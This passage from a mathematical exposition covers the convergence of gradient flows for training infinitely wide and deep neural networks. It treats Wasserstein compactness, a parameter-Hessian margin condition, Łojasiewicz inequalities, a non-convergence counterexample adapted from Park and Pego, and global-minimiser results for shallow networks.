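differs from x² by about h²x⁴/24. The error vanishes as h → 0, but the output weights 4/h² grow without bound. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, prove that this is typical. For softplus, tanh, GELU and similar activations, and any polynomial target of degree at least two, a large enough network and data set give a loss with infimum zero and no minimiser. Gradient flow that starts from a low enough loss then diverges. The result does not extend to ReLU networks, which do have minimisers in this setting. In experiments on handwritten digits and on partial differential equations, Kranz and colleagues also saw the parameters grow as the loss fell.

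They also prove that the flow of a finite network with such an activation either converges to a critical point or tends to infinity. A bounded trajectory therefore converges to a critical point. But the theorem covers only finitely many parameters, and a parameter law has infinitely many degrees of freedom.

### Bounded second moments are not enough

If the second moments stay bounded, some subsequence of the laws converges narrowly. As Lanzetti, Bolognani and Dörfler (2022) recall in *First-order Conditions for Optimization in the Wasserstein Space*, W2 convergence is narrow convergence together with convergence of the second moments to that of the limit. The subsequence need not converge in W2, because a vanishing share of the neurons can carry a fixed share of the second moment, as in the earlier example with mass 1/n at distance √n.

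A corresponding criterion for compactness appears in *Variational Analysis in the Wasserstein Hierarchy* (2025). A set of laws is relatively compact in W2 exactly when it is tight and uniformly 2-integrable. *Tight* means that, for every δ > 0, one ball contains all but a share δ of the mass of every law in the set. *Uniformly 2-integrable* means that the tail

∫ |u|² dμ(u), over |u| > b,

tends to zero as b grows, at a rate common to all the laws. Both properties hold if all the laws live on one bounded set.

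A gradient flow can converge narrowly without converging in W2. Carrillo, Gvalani and Wu (2020), in *An invariance principle for gradient flows in the space of probability measures*, study diffusion in a potential that grows only logarithmically, which on the line is ln(1 + x²). This diffusion is the Wasserstein gradient flow of an energy that includes an entropy term. Every law along the flow has a finite second moment. The laws converge narrowly to the density 1/(π(1 + x²)), whose second moment is infinite, so they cannot converge in W2.

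The problem also arises within a single step of the minimising-movement scheme. Deng, Gangbo and Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Implicit Particle Methods for Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, replace the law by N particles and let N grow with the time step fixed. Their energy bounds give only narrow compactness, so they need a further argument to show that the minimisers converge in W2.

### Oscillation across depth

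A set of deep networks can fail to be compact even when none of their parameters is large. An example is the earlier networks with parameters alternating between 1 and −1 from block to block, now with 2ⁿ equal blocks. Any two of them with different n ≥ 1 disagree on exactly half of the depth, so the layerwise distance between them is √(½ · 4) = √2. No subsequence therefore converges, although each layer's law is always one of the same two point masses.

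These networks do converge if depth is treated as an extra coordinate, and Isobe proves that closed balls for the layerwise distance D are narrowly compact in that setting. Compactness in D itself requires controlling the tails and how abruptly the laws change with depth.

### How the penalty confines the neurons

The weight penalty keeps the second moment below 2J(η₀)/ε throughout training, where η₀ is the initial layerwise law. In the logistic example, adding the penalty ½εu² with ε = 0.1 gives the bound |u| ≤ 3.7, and the parameter settles at about 1.63 instead of diverging. Kranz and colleagues also note that a squared penalty always restores a minimiser.

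To control the tails, Isobe follows individual neurons. By the earlier formula for the gradient of J, a neuron at depth s, with features X_s and costates p_s, satisfies

d|θ|²/dt = −2ε|θ|² − 2θ·E[D_θv(X_s, θ)ᵀp_s].

The bound on the second moment keeps the features and costates in a bounded region at every depth and training time. The derivative D_θv grows at most like |θ|^q, where q = max(p − 1, 0) and p is the growth exponent of v. With a constant C that may change from line to line,

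d|θ|²/dt ≤ −2ε|θ|² + C(1 + |θ|^(1+q)).

Since p < 2, the exponent 1 + q is below 2, and the penalty wins once |θ| is large. Young's inequality absorbs the last term and leaves

d|θ|²/dt ≤ −C₁|θ|² + C₂,

with positive constants that do not depend on the neuron, its depth or the training time. Integrating gives |θ(t)|² ≤ max(|θ(0)|², C₂/C₁). If all neurons start in one bounded region, they therefore stay in another for all time.

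When D_θv is bounded, let G be a bound on the length of the gradient of L. Then 2G|θ| ≤ ε|θ|² + G²/ε, so we can take C₁ = ε and C₂ = G²/ε. Each neuron's distance from the origin never exceeds the larger of its initial value and G/ε.

The argument fails at p = 2, because the loss may push a neuron outwards as strongly as the penalty pulls it back. This can happen with the standard block uσ(w·x + b) with trainable u, since its derivative in w grows like |u|.

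A Gaussian initial law has unbounded support, but the differential inequality still gives |θ(t)|² ≤ |θ(0)|² + C₂/C₁ for every neuron. The tails of the initial law therefore control the tails at all later times, and the laws remain uniformly 2-integrable. For a shallow network with the same penalty and growth bounds, this makes the orbit relatively compact in W2. For a deep network it is not enough, because the laws could still oscillate across depth.

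### The parameter-Hessian condition

To rule out oscillation, Isobe limits the curvature of v in θ. Recall that the second derivative of v in θ has norm at most a constant times 1 + |x|², and call this constant C_θθ. The *margin* at radius R is

a_R = ε − C_θθ · sup E[|p_s|(1 + |X_s|²)],

where the supremum runs over all depths s and all layerwise laws with second moment at most R². The *parameter-Hessian condition* is that a = a_R is positive for R = √(2J(η₀)/ε) + 1. This radius is large enough to include every law along the flow.

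The condition makes the first variation of J strongly convex in θ at each depth. Its Hessian in θ is ε times the identity plus the average of the second derivative of v weighted by the costate, and no eigenvalue of the sum is below a. Two neurons θ and θ̃ in the same layer therefore satisfy

d|θ − θ̃|²/dt ≤ −2a|θ − θ̃|²,

so they approach each other at least as fast as e^(−at).

If v is affine in θ, its second derivative in θ is zero and the margin equals ε. This covers a network that trains only its output weights, as well as the earlier example with v = θ and the loss c(1 + cos X₁), where J is not convex. The margin concerns the first variation as a function of θ with the layerwise law held fixed. J can still be non-convex because the features and costates change with the law.

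For other networks, Isobe gives a bound that one can compute before training. Let C₀ be the constant in the growth bounds on v and D_θv, C_x the constant in the bounds on derivatives that involve x, and B the largest norm of an input. Then

a_R ≥ ε − C_θθ e^(C_x(1+R²)) (1 + R_X²) M,

where R_X = (B + C₀(2 + R²)) e^(C₀(2+R²)) bounds the features, and M is the largest norm of the gradient of ℓ for outputs of norm at most R_X. If the right-hand side is positive, the condition holds. For a fixed initial law, a large enough ε always achieves this, because R does not grow as ε increases. Multiplying v by a small enough constant works too, but it changes the model.

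The exponentials make this bound very pessimistic. A direct estimate is better for Isobe's example v = tanh(θ₁x + θ₂) − tanh(θ₃x + θ₄), where |v| ≤ 2 and C_θθ = 0.77. With inputs and targets in [−1, 1], the squared loss and all parameters starting at zero, the features stay within [−3, 3], and ε = 160 is enough to satisfy the condition. But such a large penalty nearly prevents learning. With one training example, input 1 and target −1, training moves the output only from 1 to about 0.95. A smaller ε may also satisfy the condition, since the estimate is sufficient but not necessary.

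The contraction also draws all the neurons in a layer together, so any limit of the flow has a single point mass in each layer. An infinitely wide layer then computes no more than one neuron could. The condition therefore excludes any limit in which the neurons of a layer specialise in different features, although such specialisation is much of the reason for using wide layers.

### Comparing neighbouring layers

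Isobe assumes that the initial law has bounded support and is regular in depth, in the sense that

∫ W2(η_{s+h}(0), η_s(0))² ds ≤ Kh²

for some constant K and every shift h between 0 and 1, with the integral from 0 to 1 − h. A single jump violates this. If the law jumps from a point mass at 1 to one at −1, the integral is 4h for small h, which is far more than Kh².

With a positive margin, the laws at two depths s and r then satisfy

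W2(η_s(t), η_r(t)) ≤ e^(−at) W2(η_s(0), η_r(0)) + (C/a)|s − r|,

where C does not depend on training time. To see why, take the initial neurons of layer r and move them with the velocity field of layer s. The resulting law differs from η_s(t) only because the neurons started in different places. Both laws follow the same contracting velocity field, so their distance is at most the first term.

It differs from η_r(t) only because the velocity fields differ. The features and costates solve differential equations in depth with bounded right-hand sides, so they change by at most a constant multiple of |s − r| between the two layers, even if the parameters jump. The velocities at any θ therefore differ by at most C|s − r|. The gap g between the two positions of one neuron starts at 0 and satisfies dg/dt ≤ −ag + C|s − r|, so it never exceeds (C/a)|s − r|, which is the second term.

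The inequality and the regularity of the initial law together bound the mean squared speed at which η_s(t) changes with s, uniformly in t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, W2(η_s(t), η_r(t)) is then at most a fixed multiple of √|s − r|. The laws on a common bounded set form a compact set in W2, so the orbit is relatively compact in D by the Ascoli–Arzelà theorem.

The initial law satisfies depth regularity trivially if every layer is infinitely wide and starts from the same distribution, because the law is then constant in depth. Independently initialised layers of finite width do not satisfy it, as noted earlier.

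The inequality gives compactness even without this assumption. Its derivation uses only the bounded support of the initial law and the positive margin. For any δ > 0, the first term is below δ after a long enough time T, however rough the initial law is. If we divide the depth into blocks so short that the second term is also below δ within each block, then for every t ≥ T the law η(t) is within 2δ of one that is constant on each block. These block-constant laws form a compact set, and so does the part of the orbit up to time T. Finitely many balls of radius 3δ therefore cover the whole orbit. Since δ was arbitrary and the space is complete, the orbit is relatively compact.

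Isobe states the derivative bounds and the analyticity of v and ℓ as a single assumption, but analyticity does not help to confine the flow. For example, let v(x, θ) = θb(x), where b is a smooth bump that vanishes outside an interval. This v is not analytic, but it satisfies the derivative bounds and has margin ε, so the orbit is relatively compact. The flow of the unpenalised logistic loss runs to infinity even though the loss is analytic. Analyticity is used only later, in the Łojasiewicz–Simon inequality.

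### Accumulation points are critical

A relatively compact orbit has at least one *accumulation point*, a law η* such that η(tₙ) → η* for some sequence of times tₙ → ∞. Every accumulation point is critical. The integral of |∂J|² over all training time is finite, so its integral from tₙ to tₙ + 1 tends to zero. We can therefore choose a time tₙ′ in each of these intervals so that the slope at tₙ′ tends to zero. The distance travelled between tₙ and tₙ′ tends to zero because the speed equals the slope, so η(tₙ′) also converges to η*. The slope is lower semicontinuous because J is λ-convex on bounded sets of laws, so |∂J|(η*) = 0.

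This is a version of LaSalle's invariance principle, a classical result about dynamical systems with a quantity that never increases. Carrillo and colleagues extend the principle to Wasserstein gradient flows. They assume that the energy is bounded below, that its sublevel sets are relatively compact for narrow convergence, and that the energy and its slope are lower semicontinuous for that convergence. The flow then narrowly approaches the set of critical points, though the result gives no rate of convergence. If the orbit is compact for a stronger distance, the flow approaches the set in that distance too.

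The principle does not require the flow to be unique. In one of Carrillo and colleagues' examples, two atoms at ½ and −½ interact through a force that vanishes at distance 1 but is not Lipschitz there. One curve of maximal slope stays at the starting law, while another brings the atoms together at 0. The principle holds for both curves, although they end at different critical points. The principle itself implies convergence to a single critical point only if there are finitely many critical points.

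According to Petit and colleagues, its application to neural networks remains open. For shallow networks without a penalty, the hypotheses on the energy can fail. Equal masses at (w, θ) and (−w, θ) contribute nothing to the output, however large w is, so a set of probability measures with bounded loss need not be narrowly compact. The loss is also not always lower semicontinuous under narrow convergence, as the product example showed. Carrillo and colleagues also allow compactness to be assumed only along the flow, but one would then have to derive it from the training dynamics. Barboni and colleagues consider convergence hard to justify in advance for residual networks too, and cite simple architectures whose gradient flow does not converge.

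Petit and colleagues therefore assume that the flow converges in W2, and use the escape of mass to rule out limits that are not minimisers. Isobe's penalised networks do have relatively compact orbits, so their flows approach the set of critical points in D. That set may be a continuum, and compactness alone does not prevent a flow from drifting along it forever without converging.

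## Why the trajectory settles at one point: analyticity and the Łojasiewicz inequality

A bounded gradient flow can drift forever along a continuum of critical points, even with only a few parameters and an infinitely differentiable loss. *Convergence problems in nonlocal dynamics with nonlinearity* (2022) describes such a flow, which circles the unit sphere without settling at one point.

### A smooth loss with an endless spiral

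In the plane one can check an example by hand. The one below is adapted from Absil, Mahony and Andrews. In polar coordinates (r, φ), let f = 0 for r ≥ 1, and for ½ < r < 1 let

f = e^(−1/(1−r²)) [1 − A(r) sin(φ − 1/(1−r²))], with A(r) = 4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1 − r²)⁴).

Any smooth continuation to the inner disc works. The exponential factor and all its derivatives vanish at r = 1, so f is smooth there too. Differentiating f shows that the spiral φ = 1/(1 − r²) is a trajectory of the gradient flow. Along it r increases towards 1 and φ tends to infinity, so the trajectory circles the origin infinitely often and returns arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle.

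On the spiral, f = e^(−φ), so each turn divides the loss by about 535. Near the circle, the slope |∇f| is almost equal to f. The point must therefore travel a distance of about 1 to reduce the loss by a factor of e, however small the loss already is, so the total length of its path is infinite.

Łojasiewicz proved in 1963 that analytic functions cannot be this flat. A function is *analytic* if it equals its Taylor series near every point. The function f above is not, because its Taylor series at a point of the unit circle is zero but f is positive just inside. If J is an analytic function of finitely many variables and x* is a critical point, there are constants C, r > 0 and an exponent α with 0 < α ≤ ½ such that

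|J(x) − J(x*)|^(1−α) ≤ C|∇J(x)| whenever |x − x*| < r.

This is the *Łojasiewicz inequality*. For J(x) = x² it holds with α = ½, and for J(x) = x⁴ with α = ¼. A flatter function has a smaller exponent, and the spiral would need α = 0.

### A finite length forces a limit

In a metric space, the slope |∂J| takes the place of |∇J|. Let η(t) be a curve of maximal slope for a continuous functional J, and let η* be an accumulation point of the curve. J then decreases to J* = J(η*). Write g(t) for the remaining gap J(η(t)) − J*. If g reaches zero, the curve stops. Until then, g falls at the rate |∂J||η′|, and wherever the Łojasiewicz inequality holds, the chain rule gives

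−d(g^α)/dt = α g^(α−1) |∂J| |η′| ≥ (α/C)|η′|.

Integrating this from t onwards bounds the length of the rest of the curve:

remaining length ≤ (C/α) g(t)^α.

Unlike the energy-dissipation identity, this estimate bounds the distance travelled over all time, and a curve of finite length in a complete space converges.

The inequality holds only within some distance r of η*, so we must also show that the curve eventually stays in this ball. Since η* is an accumulation point and g tends to zero, there is a time at which the curve is within r/2 of η* and (C/α)g^α is below r/2. After that time, the curve would have to travel at least r/2 to reach the edge of the ball, but the bound keeps its length below r/2. It therefore stays in the ball and converges, and the limit must be η*. The argument requires the inequality at only one accumulation point, even if η* belongs to a continuum of critical points.

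The exponent also determines the rate. Since speed equals slope,

dg/dt = −|∂J|² ≤ −g^(2−2α)/C².

For α = ½, the gap decays at least as fast as e^(−t/C²) and the distance to the limit at least as fast as e^(−t/(2C²)). For α < ½, the gap is at most of order t^(−1/(1−2α)) and the distance at most of order t^(−α/(1−2α)). These rates apply once the curve has entered the ball and stays there, but the argument gives no bound on how long that takes.

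### Versions for metric spaces

Hauer and Mazón (2017), in *Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz-Simon inequality for gradient flows in metric spaces*, develop this theory for curves of maximal slope. Following Kurdyka, they allow another increasing function ψ in place of the power, provided that ψ′(g)|∂J| ≥ 1, and the remaining length is then at most ψ(g). They also give conditions under which the flow reaches its limit in finite time, as it does for J(x) = |x|, where the slope stays at 1 until the flow reaches the minimum. To find the best ψ, they follow a *talweg*, a curve along the valley floor of the functional. The entropy–entropy production inequalities used for flows with noise are special cases of their inequality.

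The *Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality* is the case in which α = ½ and J* is the global minimum value, so |∂J|² is at least a constant times J − inf J. Wherever it holds, every critical point is a global minimiser. The general inequality does not imply this, because its J* is the value at the chosen critical point, which need not be a global minimiser.

The earlier example with v(x, θ) = θ and loss c(1 + cos X₁) shows the difference between the PL and Łojasiewicz inequalities. For c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the point mass at 8.42 is a critical point where J exceeds its global minimum by 3.56. The PL inequality fails there because the slope is zero and the gap is positive. But the Łojasiewicz inequality holds around this point with α = ½, and flows that start nearby converge to it exponentially.

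The accumulation point and the ball around it are usually not known in advance. Dello Schiavo, Maas and Pedrotti (2023), in *Local Conditions for Global Convergence of Gradient Flows and Proximal Point Sequences*, instead state their assumptions in terms of the initial data. Suppose that the inequality with J* = inf J holds in the ball of radius r around the starting point, and that (C/α)(J(η₀) − inf J)^α < r. By the length bound, the curve is then too short to leave the ball, so it converges to a global minimiser. Dello Schiavo and colleagues prove results of this kind for lower semicontinuous functionals on complete metric spaces, with sharp rates for the flow, and also treat its discretisation by the minimising-movement scheme. They do not need compactness, but the initial loss must be small relative to the size of the region where the inequality holds. Barboni and colleagues' convergence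 result for deep networks has a restriction of this type.

### Why analyticity is not enough for parameter laws

Even a quadratic function can violate the Łojasiewicz inequality when it has infinitely many variables. Consider sequences x = (x₁, x₂, …) with Σx_k² finite, and let J(x) = ½Σx_k²/k. At a point whose only nonzero coordinate is x_k = δ, the gap to the minimum is δ²/(2k) and the slope is δ/k. The ratio of gap^(1−α) to slope is proportional to δ^(1−2α)k^α. For any fixed δ, this ratio tends to infinity as k grows, so no constant C works on any ball around 0.

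The flow still converges, since each coordinate decays like e^(−t/k), but no rate holds for all starting points. The inequality fails because infinitely many directions have curvature close to zero. Simon extended Łojasiewicz's theorem to infinite dimensions by requiring the Hessian at the critical point to be a *Fredholm* operator, which rules this out. For a symmetric operator, this means that only finitely many independent directions are flat and the curvature in the others stays away from zero.

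Isobe proves an inequality of this type for deep networks with a fixed weight penalty ε > 0. The convergence theorem makes the same assumptions as the compactness result: the derivative bounds on v, an initial law with bounded support and regularity in depth, and the parameter-Hessian condition at the initial value of J, with margin a > 0. It also requires v to be analytic and the loss ℓ to be analytic in the output.

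The curve of maximal slope starting at η₀ then converges to a single critical point of J in the layerwise distance D as t → ∞.

This critical point need not be a minimiser. The cosine example satisfies every assumption, and its flow to 8.42 ends far above the minimum. The theorem does not require J to be displacement convex or to satisfy a PL inequality, nor does it require a small initial loss. Scagliotti earlier proved convergence for a differential equation whose velocity is linear in its parameters, whereas Isobe allows nonlinear dependence.

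### How the inequality for deep networks is proved

The earlier compactness argument gives an accumulation point η*, which is critical. The remaining step is to prove the Łojasiewicz inequality near η*. The proof needs second derivatives, which are awkward to work with in a space that is not a vector space.

Isobe therefore represents the law of each layer as the law of a random variable Θ_s and defines the *lift* of J by J̃(Θ) = J(law of Θ). The family Θ = (Θ_s) belongs to a Hilbert space, called L² here, whose squared norm is the mean of |Θ_s|² over depth and over the random outcomes. All the random variables are defined on the unit square. The first coordinate is enough to describe η*, and the second provides extra randomness so that an atom of η* can split. For instance, if η* has all its mass at 0 and a nearby law has mass ½ at each of δ and −δ, the second coordinate determines which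 half of the mass moves to δ and which to −δ.

With this extra coordinate, every layerwise law ζ has a representative whose L² distance from a fixed representative Θ* of η* is D(ζ, η*). The gradient of J̃ at that representative has norm |∂J|(ζ). A Łojasiewicz inequality for J̃ near Θ* therefore gives one for J near η*, with the same exponent.

The gradient of the lift is the earlier gradient of J, evaluated at the random parameters Θ_s. It applies a nonlinear function to each value of Θ_s, and such maps are generally not differentiable in L². For example, Θ ↦ sin Θ is not differentiable at Θ = 0. If h equals 1 with probability δ and 0 otherwise, then h has norm √δ, and the error sin h − h of the linear approximation has norm about 0.16√δ. The error does not shrink relative to h as δ → 0, because h is small only on average.

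The difficulty disappears in L∞, the space of bounded random variables, where h counts as small only if |h| is small for every outcome. The Taylor series of the sine then converges uniformly. Isobe shows that the whole gradient of J̃ is analytic with respect to perturbations in L∞ by allowing complex parameters and solving the equations for features and costates with those parameters.

Θ* is bounded, because at a critical point the penalty balances the gradient of L, which grows more slowly than |θ|. But an inequality on an L∞ neighbourhood would not be enough, because even close to η* in D, a small share of the neurons can be far from their positions under η*. The proof therefore has to combine analyticity in L∞ with estimates in L².

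The gradient does have a derivative along a straight line in L², and Isobe splits this derivative into two operators, A + K. The operator A acts on each neuron separately, multiplying its displacement by the Hessian in θ of the first variation of J. The parameter-Hessian condition makes the eigenvalues of this Hessian at least a, so A is *coercive*.

K describes how neurons interact. Moving some of them changes the features and costates, which changes the forces on all the others. These effects pass through averages over neurons and integrals over depth, which smooth them out, and K is *compact*. Since K is also symmetric, its nonzero eigenvalues can accumulate only at zero. Negative eigenvalues can make J non-convex, but only finitely many lie below −a/2.

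Let Q be the operator that raises each of these few eigenvalues to −a/2 and does nothing in the other directions. Then A + K + Q is at least a/2 at Θ*, and at least a/4 in a small L² ball around it. Now write h for a displacement from Θ* and consider the map

h ↦ ∇J̃(Θ* + h) + Qh.

Because of the lower bound a/4, this map has an inverse Λ near 0, and Λ stretches distances by a factor of at most 4/a. The eigenvectors that Q uses are bounded, so Λ is also analytic on the range of Q.

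For any small h, let z = Λ(Qh). As h varies, z moves on a surface with only finitely many dimensions. On this surface J̃ is an analytic function of finitely many variables, to which Łojasiewicz's original inequality applies. To return from z to h, subtract the equations that define them. This gives

‖h − z‖ ≤ (4/a)‖∇J̃(Θ* + h)‖,

and the values of J̃ at the two points differ by at most a constant times ‖∇J̃(Θ* + h)‖². The inequality tolerates an error of this size because 1 − α is at least ½. It therefore holds for J̃ on a whole L² ball, and for J on a ball in D. The reduction adapts a method of Feireisl, Issard-Roch and Petzeltová for gradients that are not smooth. The convergence theorem of Hauer and Mazón then completes the proof.

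### A slow case that can be computed

In the cosine example, A is ε times the identity. K acts only on displacements common to all neurons, which it multiplies by −c cos M, where M is the mean parameter. Coercivity can therefore fail only in the direction that shifts all neurons together. To find the exponent at 0, it is enough to give all parameters a common value u and study J as a function of u.

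Isobe considers the borderline case c = ε, in which the two contributions to the curvature at u = 0 cancel. The gap in J and the slope are then

ε(cos u − 1 + ½u²) ≈ εu⁴/24 and ε|u − sin u| ≈ ε|u|³/6.

The inequality requires |u|^(4(1−α)) to be at most a constant times |u|³ for small u, so the largest possible exponent is α = ¼. The general rates then predict a gap of order t^(−2) and a distance of order t^(−1/2). Solving du/dt ≈ −εu³/6 confirms this, with

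u ≈ √(3/(εt)) for large t.

If ε = 0.1 and u starts at 1, u is still about 0.17 at time 1,000 and 0.017 at time 100,000. When c = ε/2, the curvature at 0 is positive, α = ½, and u has fallen below 10⁻²¹ by time 1,000.

In the borderline case c = ε, convergence is slow even though J is displacement convex and the point mass at 0 is its only critical point. The PL inequality fails near this minimiser, because the squared slope divided by the gap is about ⅔εu², which tends to zero. Differences between neurons still decay like e^(−εt), so the law first contracts almost to a single atom, which then moves slowly towards 0.

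### An analytic flow that never settles

If the parameter-Hessian condition fails, the flow may not converge, even when all the functions are analytic and the orbit is relatively compact. Isobe bases a counterexample on work by Park and Pego (2023), in *Convergence and non-convergence in a nonlocal gradient flow*, who study an equation from simplified models of phase transitions. In the language of neurons, each neuron has one real parameter θ and moves at velocity

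dθ/dt = f̄ − f(θ),

where f̄ is the current average of f over all neurons. The mean parameter stays constant, because the velocities average to zero. The graph of f is N-shaped: it rises, falls and rises again.

A simple example of the mechanism is the piecewise linear f with f(θ) = θ + 1 for θ < −½, f(θ) = −θ for −½ ≤ θ ≤ ½, and f(θ) = θ − 1 for θ > ½. For any β between −½ and ½, f takes the value β at β − 1, −β and β + 1. With masses ¼, ½ and ¼ at these three points, f̄ = β, so no neuron moves, and the mean is zero for every β. Varying β gives a continuum of critical points, and the energy that the flow decreases is the same at all of them.

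Now suppose that the middle group has gained a small share δ₁ of the total mass from the left group and a small share δ₂ from the right group. As long as the mean is zero and no neuron changes group, Park and Pego find that

df̄/dt = δ₁ − δ₂ − 2(δ₁ + δ₂)f̄.

So f̄ drifts towards ½(δ₁ − δ₂)/(δ₁ + δ₂). If δ₁ is 0.0002 and δ₂ is 0.0001, the target is 1/6, and swapping the two shares changes it to −1/6. Making both shares a thousand times smaller makes the drift a thousand times slower but doesn't change the targets.

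The construction reverses the drift repeatedly by using the instability of the middle group. Because f decreases there, the distance between two neurons in the middle grows like eᵗ. A neuron that starts at a tiny distance d from the main middle atom stays near it for a time of roughly ln(1/d), then leaves for the left or right group. Park and Pego place infinitely many small atoms on alternate sides of the main one, each much closer to it than the one before. If each also has half the mass of the one before, the masses that have yet to go left and right are always in the ratio 2:1 or 1:2, and every departure reverses the ratio.

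If the starting distances shrink fast enough, f̄ comes close to each target before the next departure. It then swings forever between values near 1/6 and −1/6, and every equilibrium with |β| ≤ 1/6 is an accumulation point. This is consistent with the energy balance because the swings take longer and longer. Moving a fixed distance in time T dissipates energy of order 1/T, and these amounts have a finite sum.

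The piecewise linear f is not analytic, but Park and Pego extend the construction to f(θ) = θ³ − θ. For this f, the three solutions of f(θ) = β add up to zero, so placing mass ⅓ on each gives mean zero for every β.

To turn this into the training of a deep network, Isobe has to replace the cubic, which grows too fast for the derivative bounds. The substitute is f(θ) = εΨ(θ³ − θ), where

Ψ(y) = y/(1 + y²)^(1/3) + y/(3(1 + y²)^(2/3)).

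Since Ψ is analytic and increasing, f keeps its N shape and the three solutions still add up to zero. For large |θ|, however, f(θ) is close to εθ. The network has the single input 0, and its features have three coordinates, which the neurons change at the rates

v(x, θ) = (b(θ), θ, f(θ)),

where b is a bounded analytic function with b′(θ) = f(θ) − εθ. The loss on an output (x₁, x₂, x₃) is

x₁ + √(1 + (x₂x₃)²) − x₂x₃.

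Start every layer from the same law with mean zero. The output is then (b̄, 0, f̄), where b̄ is the average of b, and the gradient of the loss at this output is (1, −f̄, 0). With the penalty included, the gradient of J at θ is

b′(θ) − f̄ + εθ = f(θ) − f̄.

This is the equation of Park and Pego. The layers stay identical and the mean stays zero. All neurons remain in a bounded region, so the orbit is relatively compact, but for a suitable initial law it does not converge. By the length argument, the Łojasiewicz inequality must fail at every accumulation point.

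The proof fails at the coercive part. Here A multiplies the displacement of each neuron by f′(θ), which is negative throughout the middle group. Since f′(0) = −4ε/3, the margin is negative at every radius. Displacing different parts of the middle group, which contains a third of the mass, gives infinitely many independent directions of negative curvature for A, so no finite-rank correction can restore coercivity.

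### Why the counterexample needs infinitely many atoms

With finitely many atoms, nothing reverses the drift after the last departure from the middle group. Park and Pego prove that every bounded solution with finitely many atoms converges, for any locally Lipschitz, piecewise continuously differentiable f. If f̄ kept oscillating, the flow would return infinitely often to a curve of equilibria at which f′ is nonzero for every atom. Near such a curve, Taylor's formula gives the Łojasiewicz inequality with α = ½, and the length argument then traps the flow, which contradicts the oscillation. A separate argument shows that the atoms converge once f̄ does.

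For the piecewise linear f, a similar inequality holds even with infinitely many atoms, but it compares each state with an equilibrium that has the same share of mass in each group. While some atoms have not yet left the middle, this equilibrium can have the wrong mean, and the flow may never come near it. The misplaced atoms contribute very little to the W2 distance, because their total mass tends to zero, but they determine the direction of the drift.

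Non-convergence also requires very special initial conditions. For f(θ) = θ³ − θ, Park and Pego prove that a bounded solution can fail to converge only if the mean is zero and the initial law puts exactly a third of its mass at a single point and a third on each side of it. An initial law with a density has no atoms, so for this cubic it always leads to convergence.

For a network with finitely many layers and neurons, the parameter-Hessian condition is unnecessary. If v and ℓ are analytic, L is nonnegative and the penalty is positive, then J is an analytic function of finitely many parameters and the penalty keeps them bounded, so the flow converges to a single critical point by Łojasiewicz's theorem. The theorem gives no rate uniform in the width, and convergence may be slow even with three atoms. In the piecewise linear example with masses ¼, ½ and ¼, the flow converges like e^(−t) from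 suitable starting points. After small shares δ₁ and δ₂ have moved to the middle group, the exponential rate drops from 1 to 2(δ₁ + δ₂).

### Which activation functions qualify

The function tanh is analytic, so the earlier example with two tanh neurons qualifies whenever its margin is positive. Isobe notes that GELU, SiLU and Mish, all smooth relatives of ReLU, can be treated similarly.

The theorem excludes ReLU because ReLU is not analytic. For networks of finite width, one can instead use *semialgebraic* functions, whose graphs are described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. These functions may have kinks, but they still satisfy a Łojasiewicz inequality. Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues study ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (2023). If the inputs have a bounded density, every initial value has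 a gradient flow that is unique within a suitable class. If the target function and the density are also piecewise polynomial, the loss is semialgebraic, and every flow that does not diverge converges to a critical point.

Eberle and colleagues also show that the gap in the loss then falls at least as fast as a multiple of 1/t. This agrees with the general rates, since 1/(1 − 2α) is greater than 1 for every α between 0 and ½. Without a weight penalty, one has to rule out divergence separately. The semialgebraic argument also requires finitely many parameters, so it does not apply to a ReLU network described by a general parameter law.

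## Shallow networks: why a limit must be a global minimiser

A flow may converge to a critical point where the loss is high. In the product example, where a neuron (w, θ) outputs wθ and the target is 1, the flow from a point mass at (a, −a) ends at (0, 0) with loss ½. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that if a shallow network's initial law is spread widely enough and the flow converges in W2, the limit is a global minimiser. In 2026 Petit and colleagues simplified the proof, repaired one of its steps and extended it to more activation functions and to attention.

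### Output weights that keep growing

Let a neuron contribute φ(θ)w, where the output weight w is now a vector if the network has several outputs. The first variation is linear in w,

F′(μ)(w, θ) = g_μ(θ)·w.

Here g_μ(θ) measures how the network's error correlates with a neuron at θ. Without a weight penalty, g_μ is zero everywhere if μ is a minimiser. At any other critical law, g_μ is zero where the network has neurons but nonzero at some other θ. A neuron at such a θ has a negative first variation if its w points against g_μ(θ).

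The output weight of a neuron moves at velocity −g_{μₜ}(θ), so

d/dt (½|w|²) = −g_{μₜ}(θ)·w = −F′(μₜ)(w, θ).

While the first variation at the neuron stays below −η, the neuron's squared output weight therefore grows at a rate of at least 2η. But θ and the other neurons also move, so the first variation at this neuron could later become positive. Petit and colleagues identify the condition needed to prevent this. An *escape region* for a law μ is a set A of neuron parameters that contains a nonempty open set and has two associated numbers η, ε > 0. Whenever a curve of laws μₜ stays within W2 distance ε of μ, every neuron that starts in A and moves at velocity −∇F′(μₜ) must satisfy F′(μₜ)(w, θ) ≤ −η at all later times.

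For the point mass at (0, 0) in the product example, the set where w ≥ 1 and θ ≥ 1 is an escape region with ε = 1 and η = ½. If μₜ is within distance 1 of the point mass, then ∫(w² + θ²) dμₜ ≤ 1, so the output m = ∫wθ dμₜ is at most ½. For a neuron in the set, both coordinates then increase under the equations dw/dt = (1 − m)θ and dθ/dt = (1 − m)w, so the neuron stays in the set. The first variation at the neuron, −(1 − m)wθ, is at most −½.

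The global convergence theorem assumes that R is convex, that φ has a bounded, Lipschitz derivative, and that every law that does not minimise F has an escape region. It also assumes that the initial law has *full support*, meaning that every nonempty open set has positive mass. Under these assumptions, if the flow converges in W2 to a law μ, then μ is a global minimiser of F.

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that μ is not a minimiser, and let A be its escape region. From some time t₀ on, μₜ is within ε of μ. The flow up to t₀ moves parameter space by a continuous map with a continuous inverse, so μ at time t₀ still has full support, and A contains some mass p > 0. The squared output weight of each neuron in this mass grows at a rate of at least 2η, so

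∫|w|² dμₜ ≥ 2ηp(t − t₀).

The right-hand side tends to infinity, but laws that converge in W2 have bounded second moments. This contradiction proves the theorem. The argument gives no bound on how long the flow can stay near a law that is not a minimiser, since p may be extremely small.

### The product example from Gaussian weights

The product example can be solved exactly from an initial law with full support. Let S = ∫(w² + θ²) dμₜ. The equations of motion give

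dm/dt = (1 − m)S and dS/dt = 4(1 − m)m,

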